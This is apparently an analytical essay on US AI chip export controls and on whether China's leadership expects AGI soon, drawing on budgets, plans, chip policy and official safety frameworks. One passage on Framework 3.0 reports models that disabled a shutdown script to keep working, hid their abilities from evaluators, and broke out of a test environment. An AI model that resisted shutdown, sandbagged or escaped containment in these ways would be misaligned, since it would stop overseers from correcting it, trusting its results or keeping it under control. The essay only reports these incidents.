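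Controls reveal less about a government's expectations when it does little to enforce them. In November 2026 the New York Times reported on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) summarizes what investigators want to know about the company. Three weeks after the bureau's 2023 ban on sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore entity. Four days later Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider, although it had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. Because Megaspeed was a Singapore company on paper, suppliers could ship to it without a licence.

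Huang, who had resigned over the affair and then returned, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law. The company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026), and the Justice Department was still investigating. McGuire, who wants tighter controls, thinks the most important question was how many chips reached China, and Huang didn't answer it.

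Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, told the hearing that there would be a winner in "the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The remark may reflect a belief in AGI, but Scott never used the term, and a senator opening a hearing on smuggled chips has good reason to make the chips sound important. However, he was criticizing a company whose chief executive the president had publicly supported. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17.

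The administration had already responded. On November 16 the bureau filed a rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also restricts renting. A data centre in any country now needs a licence to provide companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, with a significant volume of computing power. Chinese firms had been renting American chips abroad since the first controls, and the bureau now wanted to stop them from using those chips to train advanced models. (It called the models "Super Intelligence", as Trump's renaming order required.)

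Morrison Foerster gives the limit as a combined processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take them more than ten years. So the drafters were trying to do more than stop China from training the very largest models. In its reasons, the bureau refers to running models as well as training them, and to weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

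One exception suggests that the drafters cared about advanced AI in particular. The rule doesn't apply to computing for recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. A government that wanted to damage China's technology industry in general would have covered these systems too, although the exception also lets data centre owners keep some large customers.

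The November rule does not show that the Commerce Department has changed its mind since January. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen such a thing. The January and November rules may reflect the views of different offices, one of which had gained influence because of a scandal. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) describes the new rule as the first policy response to that scandal, so its timing is poor evidence of new expectations about AI.

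The same rule formally removed the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. In 2026, the administration thus used export law to take two models off the market and, five months later, deleted the only standing export rule written for models like them. Officials who feared powerful models might still have done both if they preferred to act case by case. But companies can infer little from a cabinet secretary's letter about which model will worry the government next.

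McGuire expected that by the end of the year Congress would pass three measures to strengthen the controls. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Legislators might choose that period because they thought the next year and a half would decide the race, or because they knew Blackwell would soon be out of date.

### Paying for enforcement

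The bureau polices exports of every kind, from machine tools to missile parts, and had $191 million to do so in 2025. Megaspeed alone bought chips worth many times that. If officials had thought that a few hundred thousand chips could decide who built AGI first, checking where the chips went would have been one of the cheapest precautions. Yet for three years after the 2022 rule, neither the White House nor Congress paid for much checking. This low spending is better evidence against great urgency than any wording in the rules, because the government would have had to pay for the checks itself.

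In his 2027 budget request, sent to Congress in April 2026, the president did propose adding $215 million to the bureau's budget, mainly to hire hundreds of agents. This would be the largest increase in the bureau's history. He requested it several months before the Megaspeed scandal, and in the same budget he proposed cutting the Commerce Department as a whole by 12%. The increase is about 13 times the one he requested for CAISI, the office that tests frontier models. On that evidence, the administration was considerably more worried about American technology reaching China than about what the technology might do at home.

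Only part of the money is for chips. The president also wanted it for investigations into whether imports threaten national security, which he uses to justify tariffs, and the new agents would pursue theft of any American technology. Some gaps in the controls would cost almost nothing to close. According to McGuire, companies can still sell AI chips without a licence to Chinese firms inside the United States, including the American affiliate of a blacklisted server maker that was one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. That affiliate could still buy the chips that run Anthropic's newest models during the 18 days in June when foreign engineers at Anthropic's offices could not use those models.

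## China's spending, rules and plans

Outsiders have little candid evidence of what Chinese leaders expect from AI. Ministers don't face hostile questions at public hearings, former officials rarely give interviews like Ben Buchanan's, and state media publish only summaries of the leadership's meetings. Analysts therefore rely on spending, rules and official wording. They mostly want to know whether China is racing to AGI, as the American commission that called for a "Manhattan Project" assumed.

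In 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published a dialogue between a believer, who thinks China is racing to build AGI, and a sceptic. The dialogue counts people as convinced about AGI only if they expect it within years rather than decades. The sceptic can therefore be right even if China's leaders want AGI eventually.

### A phrase with two translations

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Communist Party's most senior leaders, the Politburo, stressed the development of 通用人工智能. Some people translate this as "artificial general intelligence", but 通用 can also mean "general-purpose", so the phrase could describe any AI that does many different jobs, as chatbots already did. Sceptics of the first translation add that party media usually explain a big announcement afterwards. A couple of months later, an article in the party newspaper, People's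 Daily, contrasted 通用人工智能 with specialized AI and described it as being at an early stage, but didn't discuss machines that outthink people.

The phrase can also mean something close to AGI. It is in the Chinese name of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The city and two national ministries back the institute, which aims to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, avoided the ambiguity by using the English abbreviation: "AGI已是确定性事件" ("AGI is already a certainty"). Chinese official documents usually avoid foreign abbreviations, so the absence of "AGI" from them reveals little about what officials believe.

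Translation affects when China's interest in AGI seems to have begun. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces it to a 2017 national plan, which mentions 通用人工智能数学模型与理论 ("general AI mathematical models and theory"). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the March 2026 plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Both plans contain the term 通用人工智能, which can be translated as "general AI" or "AGI". Jamestown also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term, which contradicts its own quotation.

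### Processors, loans, chips and licences

After the Politburo's statement, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology included 通用人工智能 in a funding round, along with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were supposed to set up data centres with 1,024 processors by 2025. If each processor did 400 trillion useful operations a second, a centre would need more than nine months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations and nearly eight years to reach California's 10²⁶. Whatever the ministry meant by the phrase, it wasn't paying for a frontier model, though it may have been leaving those to companies.

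In January 2025 the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years. This is the largest figure cited as evidence that China's government takes advanced AI seriously. Officials from the main economic ministries attended the launch, where the bank's chairman called large models a strategic pillar of national security. Sceptics can point out that the promise averages $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, an American project to build AI data centres. The Chinese money would also support robotics, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials, although the chairman named computing centres as a priority.

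The bank's programme includes loans, bonds, insurance and leasing as well as equity. A bank that makes a five-year loan needs the borrower to earn enough to repay it, whether or not AGI arrives. A trillion yuan of lending is therefore weaker evidence of belief in AGI than a much smaller grant for a training run that nobody expected to be profitable.

The believer also cites the third round of China's state chip fund, worth $47 billion. The sceptic answers that narrower economic or military concerns could justify the money. The timing supports the sceptic, since China set up its first such fund in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati's analysis for the German think tank MERICS, reports up to 500 billion yuan in further chip subsidies. It attributes them to a drive for self-reliance, which China would have wanted after the American chip controls even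 if AGI were impossible.

The sceptic points to Baidu, which demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for the internet regulator to finish its rules and grant a licence before opening it to the public. Some other companies also waited several months for licences. The sceptic concludes that China is "speed-walking with a leash". But the licence controls what the public can use, and a company can keep training better models while it waits. The delays are good evidence that officials cared more about controlling information than about launching chatbots quickly, but weak evidence about whether they expected AGI.

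ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially about the government. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. They treated AI as one important technology among many, and usually talked about uses such as industrial automation. Spending on an earlier, much-publicized "AI megaproject" came to only about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects. The leading Chinese laboratories also had far less money than their American rivals. ChinaTalk also criticized its own question, because "China" includes both company founders who dream of AGI and officials who want practical results. Shepsle made a similar point about Congress when he called it a "they".

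The absence of a crash programme is more informative in China than in most countries, because the Chinese state has run such programmes before. One was the "two bombs, one satellite" effort, which produced its nuclear weapons and first satellite, and Xi Jinping still invokes that kind of mobilization. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government with this history would start a visible crash programme 70% of the time if it expected AGI within five years, and 2% of the time if it didn't. Seeing no programme would lower the estimated probability that it expects AGI that soon from 20% to about 7%. With the 40% used earlier for an ordinary government, the estimate fell only to 13%.

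### The case that China is pursuing AGI

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing pursues both AGI and practical uses of AI. It says that using AI throughout the economy brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research gives the state control of the underlying technology. On this view, the many official documents about using AI in factories and hospitals are not evidence against a drive for AGI.

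Jamestown cites many official acts as evidence for this. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to enter the 无人区 ("uncharted zones") of AI research. In May 2023 Beijing's city government published measures to pool computing power, fund research on large models and 探索通用人工智能新路径 ("explore new paths toward AGI"). Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and co-hosted a competition that attracted more than 300 teams. In April 2025 Shanghai started a programme covering five kinds of general AI, and Xi told the Politburo to 占领先机、赢得优势 ("seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage").

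The Jamestown Foundation is right that a government that expects AGI would still want its factories to use the AI they can already buy. But it also treats Xi's silence about AGI as evidence that he wants to build it. It writes that his 2018 speech presupposed an ambition to build AGI, although he didn't use the term, and it calls his 2025 remarks a tacit endorsement. By that reasoning, nothing Xi says could count against the claim, which is the same error Team B made about Soviet submarine detection.

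Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report in The Wire China that most influential advisers to China's leaders see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The two researchers also doubt that the top leaders consider AGI, as commonly defined, a desirable goal. The advisers' views are more direct evidence of expectations than a budget, although outsiders have to decide which advisers are influential. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also want more cooperation with China, which is easier to defend if China isn't racing to build AGI.

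Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies as competing to make AI efficient, widely used and able to work in the physical world, with AGI "less discussed" than in America. It attributes this to a shortage of chips and to government policy. A company constrained by the shortage, rather than by policy, might change direction as soon as it got more chips.

The table shows how the two sides interpret the same facts.

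| Fact | As evidence of a race to AGI | As ordinary technology policy |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo's use of 通用人工智能 in 2023 | Leaders adopted AGI as an aim | Leaders meant versatile AI, such as chatbots |
| Local "AGI" programmes | Trials of a national goal, according to Jamestown Foundation | Healthcare, city management and driverless cars, according to ChinaTalk's sceptic |
| Xi and the premier meeting the founder of the AI company DeepSeek in 2025 | State recognition of a company that wants to build AGI | Reassurance for private business, with the best seats for hardware makers |
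| AI Plus plan of August 2025 | AGI put to practical use, according to Jamestown Foundation | Wider use of AI to raise productivity, according to Arcesati |
| Lack of very large computing clusters | American controls keep the chips out | Nobody believes in AGI enough to pool the chips |

### Adoption targets and the Five-Year Plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the "AI Plus" (人工智能+) plan in August 2025. It calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the 2030 target as integrating AI across 90% of the economy, which sounds much more drastic. A worker with an AI assistant on their phone might count towards penetration without working any differently.

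Arcesati treats the percentages as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. That would explain why the plan sets such ambitious targets for something so hard to measure. In October 2026, a vice-president of a government-backed research institute said that nearly half of AI Plus uses were still at the pilot stage (Zhu, 2026, *深化拓展“人工智能+”，国常会最新部署*). The targets are poor evidence of what the government believes about AGI, because a government could want 90% adoption whether it expected AGI in 2029 or never.

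The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities for 2026 to 2030, followed in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. China Daily's *15th Five-Year Plan* highlights a commercial figure, with AI-related industries expected to exceed 10 trillion yuan, or about $1.5 trillion.

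The plan covers AGI, or general-purpose AI, in 12 characters: 探索通用人工智能发展路径. The online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* translates this as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The post's writer complained that the 140-page document gave the most important invention in history less than half a sentence, and thought the drafters probably didn't understand it. A commenter pointed out that provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on priorities in five-year plans, so even a brief mention could lead to a lot of spending.

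Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, compared the plan with the government's annual work report from the same month, which didn't mention AGI. She infers that officials see AGI as a longer-term goal, worth exploring over five years but not pressing enough to include in this year's report. This is a better argument than counting mentions, because the two documents cover different periods and the same leadership approved both.

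The plan's most urgent language is also about technologies other than AI. In Euclera's English translation, the planners promise "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in areas such as chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI comes in the next section, as one of eight frontier fields that also include nuclear fusion, deep-sea exploration and space missions. A goal to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" is listed under brain science rather than AI. China needs better chips to build AGI, so the planners could be tackling the main obstacle first, but they would also want chips for phones, cars and missiles.

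### Signs of a change in 2026

The believer's case improved in the summer of 2026, when officials pushed for the kind of concentration that ChinaTalk's sceptic had found missing. According to Paul Triolo in the DigiChina forum, the March plan included exploring the construction of ultra-large computing clusters. Less than four months later, on June 29, the State Council called for 加快 ("speeding up") work on 超大规模智算集群 ("ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters") and for supporting companies' basic research and 前沿探索 ("frontier exploration"), Wei (2026) reports in *国务院常务会议解读｜国务院常务会议部署人工智能发展有关工作*.

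However, the State Council again put practical uses first at its meeting on October 16. According to Zhu, it decided to 以落地应用牵引技术创新 ("let real-world applications pull technical innovation along") and to concentrate on the real economy. The government has also set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion). The fund's total is less than a third of what the Bank of China promised for each year.

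The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology puts China's computing capacity for AI at 2,592 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second). If the ministry counts 16-bit operations, this equals about 2.6 million of Nvidia's H200 chips. The government plans to more than quintuple capacity between 2025 and 2030, which requires growth of about 38% a year. On paper, a cluster of 100,000 H200s would need less than 4% of today's total, but much of that total consists of older or slower chips spread across many sites, and companies need a large part of it to serve existing customers.

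### Official warnings about losing control

Chinese regulators have written about AI escaping human control more openly than the debate over an AI race would suggest. In September 2025, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the framework warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also recommended "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations in which people might lose control of a system.

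The committee went further in the third version, released on September 14, 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows signs of 自我递归提升 ("recursive self-improvement"), meaning that it speeds up its own progress by helping to improve itself. The preface says people should be alert to the possibility that the speed and direction of this progress will exceed human foresight and control. The framework includes 防范失控 ("preventing loss of control") in one of its five principles and calls for shared international rules on 灾难性风险 ("catastrophic risks").

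The framework also cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities from evaluators, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The last case may be the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI had disclosed two months earlier. People who expected AI to remain a factory tool would have little reason to follow such incidents, so the framework is much better evidence that some Chinese officials take very advanced AI seriously than the phrase 通用人工智能 is.

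The framework could be meant to impress foreigners, since the committee published an English version with it. Its warnings would be harder to dismiss as diplomacy if they were aimed mainly at China's own ministries and companies. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the second version's main audience was domestic, because the regulator had released it during China's cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations the following week, and because the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. The third version also came out at the opening of cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

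The legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that companies don't have to follow the AI Safety Governance Framework, but that regulators can use it as a standard for judging them. The drafters also call promoting innovation the 第一要务 ("first priority"). Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's technical centre, said that the lack of regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails was a gap that urgently needed filling, according to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

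Sheehan and Singer found that the main motive for China's legally binding AI rules was control of politically sensitive content. VandeHei likewise writes that the leadership worries most about AI turning against the regime, and cites a September 2026 warning by the spy chief, Chen Yixin, about "cognitive warfare against China" and threats to political and ideological security. A party so intent on control also has a particular reason to dislike machines that nobody controls, even if it thinks AGI is decades away.

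ChinaTalk's believer argues that nobody would worry about extinction without believing in truly transformative AI. Such worry does imply believing that this kind of AI is possible, but people can prepare for a danger they consider remote, as Don Beyer recommended to Congress. Framework 3.0 is strong evidence that its drafters think AI could escape human control, but only moderate evidence that they expect this soon. It is weaker evidence of what the Politburo thinks, since its members may never have read it. There would be much stronger evidence of urgency if the regulator turned the passages on shutdown and human oversight into compulsory tests for the best Chinese models and accepted that this would delay them.

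### Slogans, announced funds and scarce chips

Chinese policy often starts as a short phrase from the central leadership, to which ministries and provinces then attach their own projects. Local officials want to show loyalty and win promotion, and a vague phrase lets them do so using projects they already had in mind. The city of Beijing's 2023 measures on AGI, for example, cover medicine, finance, city government and driverless cars. The number of local programmes with 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence") in their titles therefore measures how widely the phrase spread. The American renaming order similarly produced a jump in official uses of "Super Intelligence".

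This also makes local computing centres hard to interpret. Kendra Schaefer explains in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them or whether the grid could supply them. An outsider counting construction sites could have mistaken this for a national push. The new plan is meant to stop the waste by giving central planners more say over where officials build, and by linking data centres in a national network that sends work to idle ones. Such a network suits many small jobs better than training one enormous model, which developers want to do on chips that are close together.

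Analysts have even more reason to be cautious about announced sums in China than in the United States, where Congress publishes its appropriations and agencies report what they have committed. An announcement by a Chinese bank or ministry may combine new money with old, or depend on contributions from local governments that Arcesati describes as short of cash. If half of the Bank of China's trillion yuan replaced loans it would have made to the same companies anyway, the new money would be $14 billion a year instead of $28 billion. It would also be lower if companies borrowed less than the bank offered. In either case, an analyst who treated the headline figure as new spending would greatly overestimate it, even though nobody had lied about the programme.

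Scarce chips also make small clusters hard to interpret, since a government might have them because it doesn't expect AGI or because it expects AGI but can't buy enough chips. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000 if combined. Instead, their owners spread them over many small sites and left many of them underused. This weakens the shortage as an explanation for small clusters but doesn't rule it out, because companies that had bought scarce chips for their own products would have been reluctant to give them up.

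### What would separate the two readings

The best test is what China does with good chips when it can get them. When the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. Arcesati describes a mixed approach in which officials allow some foreign chips for advanced work while helping Huawei and other Chinese suppliers catch up.

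China's leaders thus gave up immediate computing power for more independence later. A government that expected AI to decide the contest with America within two years would be reluctant to make that trade. Suppose such a government would limit imports 20% of the time, and a government without that expectation 50% of the time. On these invented figures, the limits lower the estimated probability that Beijing has that expectation from 20% to 9%. They are much weaker evidence against Beijing expecting AGI in the 2030s, because a government that expected it in 2035 would have good reason to build up its own chipmakers first. Beijing may also have feared that Washington would cut off the supply again.

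The ultra-large clusters offer a second test. Strong evidence that the government expects AGI soon would be the state taking 100,000 or more of the best available chips away from other users and giving them to one developer to train frontier models. If a government with that expectation would do this 30% of the time and any other government 2% of the time, seeing it would raise the estimated probability that China's government expects AGI soon from 20% to 79%. Such a cluster would need more than 100 megawatts of electricity, so it would be difficult to hide for long. Building a cluster wouldn't be enough evidence by itself, because the government could rent it out in small pieces to thousands of manufacturers, and the Five-Year Plan aims to make computing cheaper for small companies. If chips became plentiful and officials still sent nearly all of them to regional centres and industrial uses,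 the case for the sceptic's reading would be much stronger.

A change in policy on open models would also be evidence of what Beijing believes about advanced AI. Xi promoted open-source AI in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026). Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, interprets his presence as a sign that AI was becoming a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy. It makes sense for a country that is behind to give models away to win users abroad. It makes less sense for a country that thinks its next model could give it a decisive lead, since Americans could download the model too. If Beijing ordered its leading companies to stop publishing their best models while they were still behind and needed the users, it would be giving up influence abroad to protect something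 it considered more valuable.
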